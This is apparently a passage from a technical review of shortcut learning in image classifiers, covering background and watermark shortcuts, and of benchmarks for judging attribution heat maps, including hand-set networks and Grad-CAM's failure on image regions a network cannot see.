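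The preprint of *Corner Cases* gives such examples but no overall rate, though Hidayat measured one for his digits on photographs. ConvNeXt misclassified 85% of the smallest objects in the corner of another class's background, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether most or few of those errors were predictions of the background's class. Some of the fall in accuracy must also come from removing the objects' own backgrounds, which were often informative.

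*Concept Regions Matter* (2026) separates confusions between similar classes, such as a siamang and a chimpanzee, from serious errors, such as calling a cat an airplane. The same distinction would be useful for the dog breeds, because if a network mistakes a tiny Maltese for a Shih-Tzu, the background probably didn't cause the error.

### Methods that should reduce the shortcut

Fatima and colleagues then tried to repair a ResNet-50 by training it further on images made in the same way. They called an image "easy" if the object was in one of the two larger sizes on its own background, "hard" if it was in one of the two smaller sizes on another background, and "medium" otherwise. To imitate the bias of ImageNet, they used easy images for 320 of the 400 training images per class.

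| Further training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 48.5% | 16.5% |
| Ordinary training | 74.8% | 66.7% | 57.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 60.9% | 53.1% | 46.5% |
| Retraining the last layer on balanced groups | 72.5% | 65.7% | 59.8% |

Just Train Twice, which repeats the images that an earlier network got wrong, did worse here than ordinary training. The last row shows the method of Kirichenko and colleagues, which gained about two points on the hard images and lost about as much on the easy ones.

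Changing the training images worked better. With equal numbers of images from all 12 groups, ordinary training reached an average of 62.2% on the hard images without losing accuracy on the easy ones. Moving an object to the corner then made almost no difference. But the pasted squares were in the same two places during training and testing, so the networks could have learned to look for a square there. That would be a new shortcut, and it would not help with real photographs.

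The usual forms of data augmentation (varying the training images) can make the problem worse. A standard set of augmentations raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 80.3%, but its accuracy on large objects placed in the corner of another background fell from 46.6% to 36.4%.

CutMix, one of these augmentations, may be partly responsible. It pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and divides the label between them by area. A pasted object 56 pixels wide would get 6% of the label and the background 94%, but only the object's class is correct in Hard-Spurious-ImageNet. CutMix can't be the full explanation, because the same augmentations improved accuracy on the smallest objects when they were at the centre.

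### A car, a scene and a cow

CutMix also increased reliance on the background in an experiment with two planted shortcuts. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, created a dataset called UrbanCars, in which each image has a car at the centre, another object to its right and a scene behind them. The network has to distinguish urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The scene matches the car in 95% of the training images (an alley for a sedan, or a forest road for a truck). The other object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, also matches the car 95% of the time, independently of the scene, so both cues are wrong in only 0.25% of the training images. The test set contains all eight combinations of car, object and scene equally often.

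A ResNet-50 with ordinary training scored 97.6% when the researchers weighted the combinations as in training. It scored 82.3% when only the scene was mismatched and 86.4% when only the object was mismatched. When both were mismatched, it scored 28.4%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

The combined loss of 69 points is far more than the separate losses of 15 and 11. This can happen even if the effects of the cues are additive. Suppose the car adds 2 to the margin between the logits, the right scene adds 1.5 and the right object adds 1.3, while a wrong scene or object subtracts the same amount. The margin is 1.8 with the wrong scene and 2.2 with the wrong object, so the answer is still correct. With both wrong, the margin is −0.8 and the answer changes. Testing one shortcut at a time would therefore greatly underestimate how badly this network can fail.

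Many methods that reduced one shortcut increased the other:

| Training | Loss with mismatched scene | Loss with mismatched object |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 points | 11.2 points |
| CutMix | 45.0 | 4.8 |
| Equal numbers of matched and mismatched scenes | none | 36.4 |
| Equal numbers of matched and mismatched objects | 60.2 | none |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 |

After the scenes are balanced, the scene no longer predicts the label, but the object still does in 95% of images, and it is probably easier to learn than the shape of the car. Balancing also discards about 90% of the training images, which could have contributed to the larger drop in accuracy when the object is mismatched. But a method that keeps all the images and gives more weight to the worst-performing group also increased that drop, to 26.9 points.

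Methods that try to discover the shortcut by themselves were sensitive to how long the network had trained. After one pass through the images, the network's answers matched the scene 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After the second pass, the two rates were about equal. Just Train Twice uses an early version of the network to find misleading images. With a version from the first pass, it reduced the loss from a mismatched scene to 8.1 points but raised the loss from a mismatched object to 13.3. With a version from the second pass, the loss was 23.3 points for a mismatched scene and 5.3 for a mismatched object.

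Li and colleagues designed the Last Layer Ensemble to avoid this. It trains several last layers, each on images with one cue altered, and another classifier that sets how much weight each layer gets. It worked well on both shortcuts, but the developer has to know the shortcuts in advance. Existing methods also reduced both shortcuts when given labels for both, though ordinary accuracy fell to between 71% and 92%.

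### The watermark and the carton

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut that nobody had deliberately added, a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle of many ImageNet training photographs of cartons. It gives the name of a carton factory or a contact person. None of the carton photographs in the validation set has this watermark, and ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of them, compared with 76% of images overall.

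ImageNet-W is a test set made by putting a transparent watermark at the centre of every ImageNet validation image. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4% on it, and the average drop across all the models tested was 10.7 points. The drop in accuracy overstates the shortcut's effect, because the watermark also covers part of the object. ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, so most of its new errors probably went to other classes.

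The carton photographs are better evidence. ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points with the watermark, even though covering part of an object should make it harder to recognise.

On ImageNet, the evidence that fixing one shortcut worsens another is much weaker than on UrbanCars. For instance, training on images with altered textures increased the gain on watermarked cartons from 30 to 36 points, but the validation set has only 50 carton photographs, so the difference is three images.

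### Does pretraining on more images help?

Larger training collections reduced the watermark's effect but did not remove it. One version of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with their captions, lost only 4.4 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet-W. The watermark hardly changed the average probability this version gave to "carton", but the model still recognised 12 percentage points more of the carton photographs with the watermark than without it, a difference of just six images. Li and colleagues found similar watermarks on carton images in LAION, a collection of captioned web images used to train other versions of CLIP.

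More recently, Fatima and colleagues tested a vision transformer trained as part of CLIP on 400 million captioned images and then on ImageNet. It scored 81.9% on ordinary photographs. With the smallest objects at the centre, it scored 44.8% on the objects' original backgrounds and 7.2% on other backgrounds. It depended on the background about as much as networks trained only on ImageNet. The test changes the background while keeping the object's size and position fixed, but it can't show whether this dependence came from the captioned images or from ImageNet. Testing CLIP before the ImageNet training would help to answer that. The results also don't show how the multimodal chat systems of 2026 behave.

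### When context is legitimate evidence

A keyboard makes it more likely that the small grey thing beside it is a computer mouse, and a good classifier should take that into account. Suppose the alternative is a stone. Let $o$ be the object's appearance and $k$ the presence of a keyboard. If the two are independent within each class, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{mouse}\mid o,k)}{P(\text{stone}\mid o,k)} = \frac{P(o\mid\text{mouse})}{P(o\mid\text{stone})}\times\frac{P(k\mid\text{mouse})}{P(k\mid\text{stone})}\times\frac{P(\text{mouse})}{P(\text{stone})}$$

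Suppose photographs of mice and stones are equally common, and a keyboard appears in 60% of the mouse photographs and 2% of the stone photographs. A photograph with a keyboard is then 30 times as likely to show a mouse as a stone. If the object is tiny and its appearance favours a stone by 2 to 1, the combined odds are still 15 to 1 in favour of a mouse. If the object is large and its appearance favours a stone by 1,000 to 1, the combined odds are about 33 to 1 in favour of a stone.

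Even an ideal classifier would depend more on the background as the object shrinks, so some of what Fatima and colleagues observed is reasonable for ordinary photographs, where backgrounds usually match. But the smallest objects still contained a lot of usable evidence. On other backgrounds, ResNet-50 originally recognised 12% of them at the centre and 7% in the corner. After training on equal numbers of images from all groups, it recognised about 54%. Lost detail therefore can't explain most of the original failure, even allowing for what the network may have learned about pasted squares.

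Classifiers can also choose a class from the context and ignore the object. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023) shows photographs of bird feeders with no birds, which four ImageNet models classified as "hummingbird". This may be a fair guess if none of the 1,000 classes fits the picture, but it is harder to defend for the feeders with bees on them, since "bee" is an ImageNet class.

As with the water birds and their backgrounds, whether the keyboard is a shortcut depends on the task, but it also depends on where people will use the model. A program that sorts office photographs can reasonably use the keyboard to recognise a mouse, but one that looks for desks without a mouse can't.

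The same difficulty arises with traffic signs. A wildlife warning sign usually stands on a country road, so the scenery helps to identify it. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, call it debatable whether such correlations are spurious or legitimate. They generated images of 82 kinds of German sign, either in their most probable surroundings or in random ones, with three ranges of camera angle. They also note that a network may need the pixels just outside a sign to detect its outline, so using the background doesn't always mean using the scenery. A car may have to identify a wildlife sign at the edge of a town, so the useful test is whether the network still recognises the sign there.

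## A network with hand-set weights, and why trained ones make poor answer keys

Many benchmarks that score attribution maps against an answer key use a synthetic dataset, so the designer knows which pixels determine the label. These benchmarks depend on the assumption that a network trained on the dataset must use those pixels if it labels new images correctly. A good attribution map would then have to mark them.

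When either of two objects is enough to determine the label, as in the two-object experiment, a network can ignore one of them without losing accuracy, so we can't infer from its accuracy that it uses a given object.

### A correct map with a low score

Suppose a network relies only on an edge object of 16 pixels and ignores a central object of 64 pixels. Precision is the share of a map's marked pixels that are in the answer key, and recall is the share of the key that the map marks. The F1 score combines them:

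$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An answer key that marks both objects has 80 pixels. Against this key, a map that marks exactly the edge object is correct and has a precision of 1, but its recall is 16/80 = 0.20 and its F1 is 0.33. A map that marks only the central object is completely wrong, yet it also has a precision of 1, with a recall of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.89.

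| What the map marks | F1, key of both objects | F1, true key (edge object) | Share of the map inside the key of both objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge object only | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Central object only | 0.89 | 0 | 1 |
| Both objects | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |

A researcher who scored maps by F1 against an answer key that marks both objects would rank the correct map last and prefer a method that marks every object the designer added. The size of the error depends partly on how large the objects were drawn. If the network had used the larger object, the correct map would have scored 0.89.

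### Benchmarks with one useful object

One way to protect the argument is to ensure that nothing else in the image predicts the answer. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses computer-rendered scenes of 3 to 10 solid objects on a plain grey surface. The network receives a scene and a question, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. The objects' colours, sizes, shapes, materials and positions vary at random, so a network that ignored the sphere could only guess.

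For about 40,000 simple questions, the key is the one object that the question asks about. Another 100,000 questions can involve comparing or counting objects. The researchers made three alternative keys for these, because there is more than one way to define which objects are relevant.

The network might still use only part of the sphere, since any patch of its surface shows the material. Arras and colleagues recognised this and criticised measures that reward a map for covering the whole object. Their relevance mass accuracy, the share of a map's total score that falls inside the key (as in the last column of the table), doesn't penalise a map for omitting parts of the key. But if the key contains two redundant objects, the correct map and the completely wrong map both get a perfect score.

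They also proposed relevance rank accuracy, which is stricter than they suggest. For a key of K pixels, it takes the K highest-scoring pixels and measures the share that lie in the key. The edge-only map gives a score to only 16 pixels, so with a key of 80 pixels its accuracy would be little more than 0.20.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* takes a similar approach to classification with a benchmark of six shapes. The shapes vary at random in colour, rotation, size and position, and the test backgrounds do not appear in the training set. The trained networks classified about 99% of the test images correctly.

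That accuracy shows the networks used the shapes. Colour, position and background don't predict the class, so a network that ignored the shape would be correct about one time in six. But the answer key contains the whole of each shape, and the networks might have used only the corners.

This matters because the paper compares maps with the key by cosine similarity. If a map evenly marks a share $q$ of the key and nothing else, its similarity is $\sqrt{q}$. A correct map of corners that make up 15% of the shape would score 0.39, while a map that marked the whole shape and an equal area of background would score 0.71.

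The researchers then used this similarity to decide which other evaluation measures to trust, so errors in the answer key could affect their recommendation. As a partial safeguard, they repeated the comparison on images of artificial birds that Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth made for *FunnyBirds*, where each part's importance is measured by removing it.

The answer-key argument is therefore reasonable only if only one object in the image predicts the label, the network does well on new images, and the score doesn't require a map to cover the whole object. Even then, accuracy shows only that the network uses something about that object. If two objects predict the label, the designer can reassign one of them at random in the training images, so that it no longer predicts the label or belongs in the key.

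### Keys defined from the data

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) defines its answer key from the data, not from the network. Each image shows a T-shaped or L-shaped figure on a noisy background. In the simplest version, the T is always near the top left and the L near the bottom right. The key includes both places in every image, because the absence of one figure is as informative as the presence of the other.

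A network could solve this version by checking only the top left, a possibility the two-object experiment also left open. Clark and colleagues write that using only a subset of the key "must be considered equally correct", so they included a measure like relevance mass accuracy among their scores. In another version, the figures appear in random positions and orientations, which removes the position cue.

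Their definition of importance causes a different problem. It requires a pixel to be statistically associated with the label, but pixels without that association can still help a network classify correctly. Suppose the brightness of pixel A is a signal, +1 or −1 depending on the class, plus a lighting level anywhere between −3 and 3. The brightness of pixel B is the lighting level alone. A network that uses only A can be right at most two-thirds of the time, while one that computes A − B recovers the signal exactly and is always right.

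Pixel B alone carries no information about the class, but changing it changes the network's output. Statisticians call B a suppressor variable. Clark and colleagues deliberately created such pixels by smoothing the background noise so that neighbouring pixels vary together, and they count it as an error if a map marks them. They report that popular mapping methods often did no better than random maps or simple edge detectors. Some of the apparent errors could be accurate descriptions of networks that used the background to cancel noise.

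*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "ground truth": the features that determine the label in the process that generated the data, and the features that influence the model's prediction. A scientist who wants to find out which parts of a scan are related to a disease may want the first, but someone checking whether a classifier uses a shortcut needs the second. For that check, an answer key defined from the data can include pixels that the network ignores and leave out pixels that it uses.

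### Training a network to follow a known rule

Another approach is to choose the training data so that only one rule fits, and then check that the network learned it. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) uses black images of 64 by 64 pixels with up to three white objects in random places: a letter (A or B), a box of 10 by 10 pixels and a box of 4 by 4. Any or all of the objects can be absent, which makes 12 kinds of image.

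The researchers label the images by a rule, for example "class 1 if both boxes are present, otherwise class 0". They train a convolutional network on every kind of image that the rule labels, then test it on new images of each kind. With the two-box rule, its accuracy was nearly perfect on all 12 kinds. Testing each kind separately uses the crossed test set again, and it gives much better evidence than overall accuracy, because a network that used the letter or only one of the boxes would get some kinds wrong.

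Kim and colleagues tested ten mapping methods, some of them in several versions, on networks that followed seven different rules. They called a method successful if it put more than half of its total score on the relevant objects. When the rule involved a single object, most methods reached that level on average, but plain gradients and three related methods did not. When the rule combined several objects, the averages mostly fell below half. Results worsened further when they replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums.

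Even a network that classifies every kind of image correctly may not follow the rule that the answer key assumes. Suppose the rule is "class 1 if the large box is present". The large box has 100 pixels and the small one has 16, so if the letter has fewer than 84 and the objects don't overlap, a network could be right on all 12 kinds of image by counting white pixels and answering 1 when there are at least 100. But each white pixel of the letter would raise the network's logit, so a faithful map of the logit would mark the letter, which the key treats as irrelevant. Comparing the logits of two images that differ only in the letter would reveal this.

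### Setting the weights by hand

Zhang and colleagues avoid the uncertainty by setting the network's weights by hand instead of training it, so they know what it computes. *ShapBPT* (2026) offers a simpler version of the idea. It compares maps on photographs, concedes that a trained model may recognise an object from partial details, and repeats its experiment with a formula in place of the network. The formula outputs the share of the answer key's pixels that are visible, so each of those pixels counts equally. However, class-activation methods can't explain the formula because it has no internal layers.

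AttributionLab uses a real network with convolutional and fully connected layers. The network's main task is to find the most common colour in an image. Each image has four patches (triangles, squares or circles) in four different colours, on a dark grey background whose red, green and blue values are all 20. About half of the pixels inside each patch, chosen at random, are also background grey. The network counts the pixels of each colour, and the counts are its logits.

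To do this, it first has to recognise exact numbers. The standard building block is the ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. For whole numbers, the following formula gives 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x-i) - \text{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

A detector for the number $N$ combines two of these:

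$$I_N(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

For example, a detector for 127 gives these results:

| Input | Greater than 126? | Greater than 127? | Detector for 127 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 127 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 128 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A colour is a combination of three numbers. To detect the colour with red value $R$, green value $G$ and blue value $B$ in a pixel with values $r$, $g$ and $b$, the network computes

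$$C = \text{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

A detector for the orange (255, 127, 0) outputs $C$ = ReLU(3 − 2) = 1 if a pixel has exactly that colour, because all three number detectors output 1. If the pixel's green value is 128 instead, a difference nobody could see, only two of them output 1, and $C$ = ReLU(2 − 2) = 0.

The next part, the accumulator, adds up the 1s for each colour. A convolutional filter whose weights are all 1 sums the pixels it covers, and moving it by its own width avoids counting any pixel twice. On a 6 by 6 image, a 3 by 3 filter produces four partial sums, which a 2 by 2 filter then adds.

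Since a trained network is unlikely to have such regular weights, Zhang and colleagues also built a less regular accumulator. In this version, several filters with uneven weights cover the same pixels, and the next layer combines them so that each pixel's total weight is 1. For instance, if one filter weights two pixels by 0.3 and 0.8 and another weights them by 0.7 and 0.2, adding the results gives each pixel a weight of 1. Fully connected layers then pass the counts on unchanged, so that the network has the usual structure of an image classifier.

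The answer key gives +1 to every pixel of the most common colour, −1 to every pixel of the other three patch colours and 0 to the background. The other three colours get negative values because their pixels lower the probability of the most common one.

This key is exact for the counts but not for the probabilities. If $n_k$ is the number of pixels of colour $k$, and $p_1$ is the probability of the winning colour, the softmax function gives

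$$\frac{\partial p_1}{\partial n_k} = -p_1 p_k$$

for each other colour. If the second most common colour has 10 pixels more than the third, each of its pixels therefore lowers the winner's probability about 22,000 times as much. A map of the probability that gave nearly all the negative credit to the second colour would be right, but it would have a low recall for the negative pixels. Unless the network rescales its counts, which the paper doesn't mention, even a hand-set network needs a different key depending on which output the map explains.

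### What passed and what failed

Zhang and colleagues adapted precision and recall to maps with continuous scores and chose an F1 of 0.5 as the passing mark. They scaled the scores in each map to between −1 and 1. A map that gave one pixel in the key a score of 1 and all the others in the key 0.3 would have a precision of 1 and a recall of about 0.3, so it would fail with an F1 of 0.46. This test is strict, but fair if every pixel in the key matters equally.

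DeepSHAP estimates each pixel's contribution by comparing the network's internal values with those for a reference image. It located the coloured pixels well, so it passed when the researchers ignored the sign of the scores. But it often gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of the same colour, and it failed when they considered positive or negative scores separately. They conclude that the method can't reliably determine whether a contribution is positive or negative.

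The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. The researchers used a completely black reference image for DeepSHAP, although the real background was dark grey, and they found that this same mismatch made other methods fail. The paper doesn't report a version of DeepSHAP with a reference that matched the background.

Integrated gradients is one of the methods that failed with a black reference, or baseline. It averages the gradient over a series of images that change gradually from the baseline to the real image, and multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between its real and baseline values. With a black baseline, this difference is 20 for the background, so the background can get credit it doesn't deserve. A grey baseline reduces the difference to 0, so the background gets no credit. Occlusion also passed only when it covered the patches with the true background colour.

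LIME divides the image into segments, hides various combinations of them and estimates how much each segment affects the output. Every pixel in a segment gets the same score, so the result depends heavily on the segmentation program. LIME failed with Felzenszwalb. With Quickshift, it passed at a threshold of 0.5 but would have failed at 0.6. With SAM, a neural network for segmentation, it passed at both thresholds. Even a perfect outline of each patch would give an F1 of at most about 0.67, because about half the pixels inside are background and the precision would therefore be about 0.5.

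Grad-CAM, a common class-activation method, passed the test for pixels that favour the winning colour. The researchers didn't test it on the other pixels because it produces only positive scores, and they blurred the answer key to allow for its coarse maps.

### When removed pixels look unfamiliar

Researchers who have no answer key often test a map by changing pixels and watching the output. Insertion starts with a blank image and adds pixels in order of their score on the map, highest first. Deletion removes them from the full image in the same order. Sensitivity-N changes random groups of pixels and checks whether the change in the output correlates with each group's total score. All these tests create images that are unfamiliar to the network, and this unfamiliarity can change the output even when the altered pixels don't matter.

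Zhang and colleagues simulated this in their network. They added channels that respond to any colour other than the background and the colours the network counts, and connected them at random to the accumulator. Replacing a pixel with black, the usual choice, then disturbs the counts unpredictably. They ranked eight mapping methods by their F1 against the true key and by each of the three tests. They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

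| Test | Without the response to unseen colours | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

They conclude that the three tests are unreliable when the changed images are unfamiliar, but these figures are weak evidence for that. According to the captions in the paper's appendix, the F1 ranking in the left column comes from a key of all the coloured pixels, while the one in the right column comes from a key of the winning colour alone. Deletion ranks the eight methods in exactly the same order in both cases, so a change in that ranking can't explain the fall from 0.61 to 0.47.

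The published rankings also do not reproduce the published correlations. Spearman's formula, applied to those rankings with the key of all the coloured pixels in both cases, gives different figures:

| Test | Without the response to unseen colours | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Deletion | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.43 | 0.40 |

This calculation assumes that the response to unseen colours would not change the F1 ranking. Only Insertion gets clearly worse, almost entirely because DeepSHAP drops from first place to last. The appendix is also inconsistent about the comparison network. According to its heading, the network has no response to unseen colours, but according to the text below, the extra channels are still there.

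The tests did better on another of their hand-set networks, which counts the white pixels on a black background and outputs the remainder after dividing by 30. Because the background is black, replacing a pixel with black creates nothing unfamiliar. The correlations with the true key were 0.94 for Insertion, 0.98 for Deletion and 1.00 for Sensitivity-N, and the published rankings reproduce these figures. The task was different and the researchers had to adapt the tests to it, so the improvement may not be due to the background alone. But it suggests that such tests can work well when removing a pixel leaves an ordinary image.

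The isolation test in the same paper has the same weakness, since removing an object from an image is like doing a Deletion test in one large step. The simulation can't show how much the missing objects affected the trained network, because it covers unfamiliar colours but not unfamiliar arrangements. The hand-set network examines each pixel's colour separately.

### Is a hand-set network realistic?

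One objection is that few trained networks would distinguish a green value of 127 from one of 128. Their responses usually change gradually across a range of colours, while the hand-set detector's response falls to zero in a single step. A gradient-based mapping method could fail on this detector and still work well on any network people use.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one, and they limit what they claim for their test. They call a method faithful for a class of networks, such as convolutional classifiers, only if it reaches the passing mark on every network in the class. A single failure therefore shows that the method isn't faithful for the class, but passing on one network is only weak evidence that it is.

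The logic is sound, but a failure on the hand-set network matters in practice only if its cause also occurs in trained networks. The need for a correct baseline probably applies to them too, since no colour in an ordinary photograph reliably means "nothing here". LIME depends on segmentation whichever network it explains. The strange signs from DeepSHAP are harder to judge. The researchers saw similar patterns in maps of VGG16, a network trained on ImageNet, but say they can't tell which pixels VGG16 uses.

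Hand-set networks are still rare in benchmarks because, as *XAI-Units* explains, people normally train models to fit data. The paper's own hand-built networks process tables of numbers. For its image datasets, it says the map for a "well-trained model" should favour the foreground object, so those tests still depend on what the model learned.

### Measuring the key from a trained network

A compromise is to train the network normally and then measure what it uses. Hesse and colleagues did this with 50 artificial bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, wings and tail. To measure the importance of a part, they draw the same bird without it and record how much the output for its species falls. If $x$ is the original image and $x \setminus S$ is the image without part $S$, the importance is

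$$g_S = f(x) - f(x \setminus S)$$

Their training set includes birds with missing parts, so the altered images resemble images used in training. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues have extended the method to black-and-white images, tables and time series.

Because a few parts are often enough to identify the species, Hesse and colleagues also include a score that compares a map with whichever sufficient set of parts it matches best. For a network that uses only the edge object, this score would no longer penalise the correct map for leaving out the centre. But it would also give full marks to a map of the centre alone, because the central object is sufficient too. Other scores in the benchmark can catch this error because they are based on whether the network's answer changes when the parts marked by a map are removed.

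Removing one part at a time can understate the importance of redundant parts. Suppose a network outputs 1 if it detects at least one of two parts. When both are present, removing either one leaves the output at 1, so each gets an importance of 0, although removing both would change the output. Hesse and colleagues state that their method assumes a simplified model that handles each part separately, and that the real network may not do so.

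Testing every combination of parts would solve this problem. With five parts, that takes only 32 images of each bird, and networks trained on birds with missing parts should handle them. The results would give an answer key for that network, but the key would show only which parts the network uses, not which pixels within them.

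## Heat maps that mark objects the network does not use

A plausible but unfaithful heat map marks the object the reader expected, although the network based its decision on another part of the image. When the map highlights the bird in a photograph of a bird, it looks reassuring, and few readers would check whether the network had used the background.

To catch this error, researchers need a part of the image that they know the network doesn't use. The surest way to get one is to cut the connections from that part to the output.

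### A network cut off from the bottom of its images

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) modified VGG16, a convolutional network that ends in fully connected layers, so that roughly the lowest quarter of each image could not affect its output. Grad-CAM heat maps still highlighted that region.

Grad-CAM usually works on the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Each feature map is a grid that records how strongly one pattern detector responds at each position. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, let $N$ be the number of cells in the grid, and let $y$ be the logit of the class to be explained. Grad-CAM computes a weight for each feature map and then adds up the weighted maps:

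$$w_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The weight is an average over the whole grid, so every cell of a feature map gets the same weight, even if the later layers use some cells and ignore others.

Suppose a network has one feature map with two cells, and its logit is 4 times the value of the upper cell. A photograph shows two dogs, one above the other. The upper dog produces a 2 in the upper cell, and the lower dog produces a 3 in the lower cell.

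| Cell | Value | Gradient | Grad-CAM (average gradient × value) | HiResCAM (own gradient × value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper dog | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Lower dog | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Grad-CAM gives more heat to the lower dog, which has no influence on the logit. No other single weight for the map would help, because the heat on the two dogs would still be in the ratio 2 to 3. HiResCAM avoids the problem by multiplying each cell by its own gradient. Draelos and Carin, who proposed HiResCAM, warned that using a single weight per map can put heat where there should be none.

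The last feature maps of the modified VGG16 have 14 rows. Taimeskhanov and colleagues fixed at zero all the weights connecting the lower nine rows to the first fully connected layer, then trained the network on ImageNet. Each cell in the maps depends on an area of up to 196 by 196 pixels, so the five connected rows still receive information from the top 170 of the image's 224 pixel rows. The other 54 rows, 24% of the image, cannot affect the output. The network classified 66.5% of the validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without this change. The researchers attribute the small drop in accuracy to ImageNet's centred objects.

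The detectors still work in the lower nine rows, and Grad-CAM applies its weights to their responses there. It then enlarges the 14 by 14 map to the size of the image, so each cell becomes a patch about 16 pixels wide and the lowest cells cover the cut-off strip. The heat in the strip comes from the shared weights. Enlarging blurs the map a little, but not enough to spread heat from the connected rows to the strip, which begins 90 pixels further down.

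### How much heat lands in the strip

The researchers made two sets of 100 test images, each with one animal in the upper part and another of the same kind in the strip. For the first set, they joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another from the same class. For the second, they asked an image generator for photographs of one animal stacked on top of another and cropped the results to fit.

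They scored each heat map by the square root of the sum of its squared values in the strip, divided by the same quantity for the whole map. These are the averages, multiplied by 100:

| Method | What sets the weight of a feature map | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Average of the positive gradients, adjusted by higher derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
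| XGradCAM | Average gradient, with more influence for active cells | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| ScoreCAM | Output when the feature map is used to mask the image | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Opti-CAM | Search for the weights whose mask gives the highest output | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| AblationCAM | Fall in the output without the feature map | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| EigenCAM | Main pattern in the feature maps, whatever the output | 51.7 | 55.8 |
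| HiResCAM | Separate gradient for each cell | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A score of 22.7 doesn't mean that 22.7% of the heat is in the strip. A map with the same heat everywhere would score 49, so most of these methods put less heat in the strip than an even spread would. But the correct score is 0, and only HiResCAM reached it. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2025) repeats these figures and adds no new experiments.

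AblationCAM failed even though it measures real changes in the output. It removes a whole feature map at a time, so it computes a weight from the effect of the connected cells and applies it to the disconnected cells too.

HiResCAM's maps are less accurate than its score suggests. They were blank from pixel row 89 down, which is 61% of the image, but rows 89 to 170 can affect the output because the connected cells cover wide areas of the image. The score penalises heat only in the strip, so it doesn't account for heat that is missing or misplaced elsewhere.

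The problem doesn't affect all networks equally. If a network averages each feature map over all positions and then applies one linear layer, as ResNets do, the gradient is the same in every cell of a given map, so Grad-CAM's average is exact and its heat map agrees with HiResCAM's. Taimeskhanov and colleagues leave ResNet-type networks to future work. The same reasoning may explain why Grad-CAM did well on the hand-set network, which counts a coloured pixel equally wherever it appears.

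They also prove a theorem about a small network with random weights and no connection to the lower half of the image. With more than 20 detectors, Grad-CAM's expected heat at any position is above a bound that depends on the image's brightness there, in the same way in both halves. This is a weak result because Grad-CAM replaces negative values with zero, so a score that is positive only some of the time still has a positive average. The theorem also covers only untrained networks, so the results from the trained VGG16 matter more.

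Training can have an effect similar to deliberately cutting off part of an image, which nobody would do in a real application. Suppose the network in the two-object experiment was convolutional, with fully connected final layers, and used only the rectangular object at the top left. A detector for straight sides would also respond to the central rectangle. Grad-CAM would give both responses the same weight, so a reader would see heat on the central object and conclude that the network had used it.

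### Gradients on a pattern without information

In an older experiment, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) found a similar error in plain gradient maps, which have no feature-map weights to average. For *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, they created a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image has two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other in random order. One block holds a handwritten zero or one, which determines the class. The other holds a square with lines through it, which looks the same in both classes.

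A fully connected network and a ResNet18 both classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. When the researchers blacked out the block with the square, almost none of the predictions changed. Yet in all 40 images they display, the gradients of both networks marked the square's block as well as the digit. The researchers also measured the average share of the highest-scoring pixels that fell in that block, but they report it only as a curve.

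Shah and colleagues call their explanation feature leakage, meaning that the gradients for an image mark where the digit is in that image and also where it appears in other images. They tested this by training new networks on images where the digit was always at the top. The gradients of these networks marked the digit but not the square. The new networks also scored only about 55% when the digit was at the bottom, so they had mostly not learned to read digits there.

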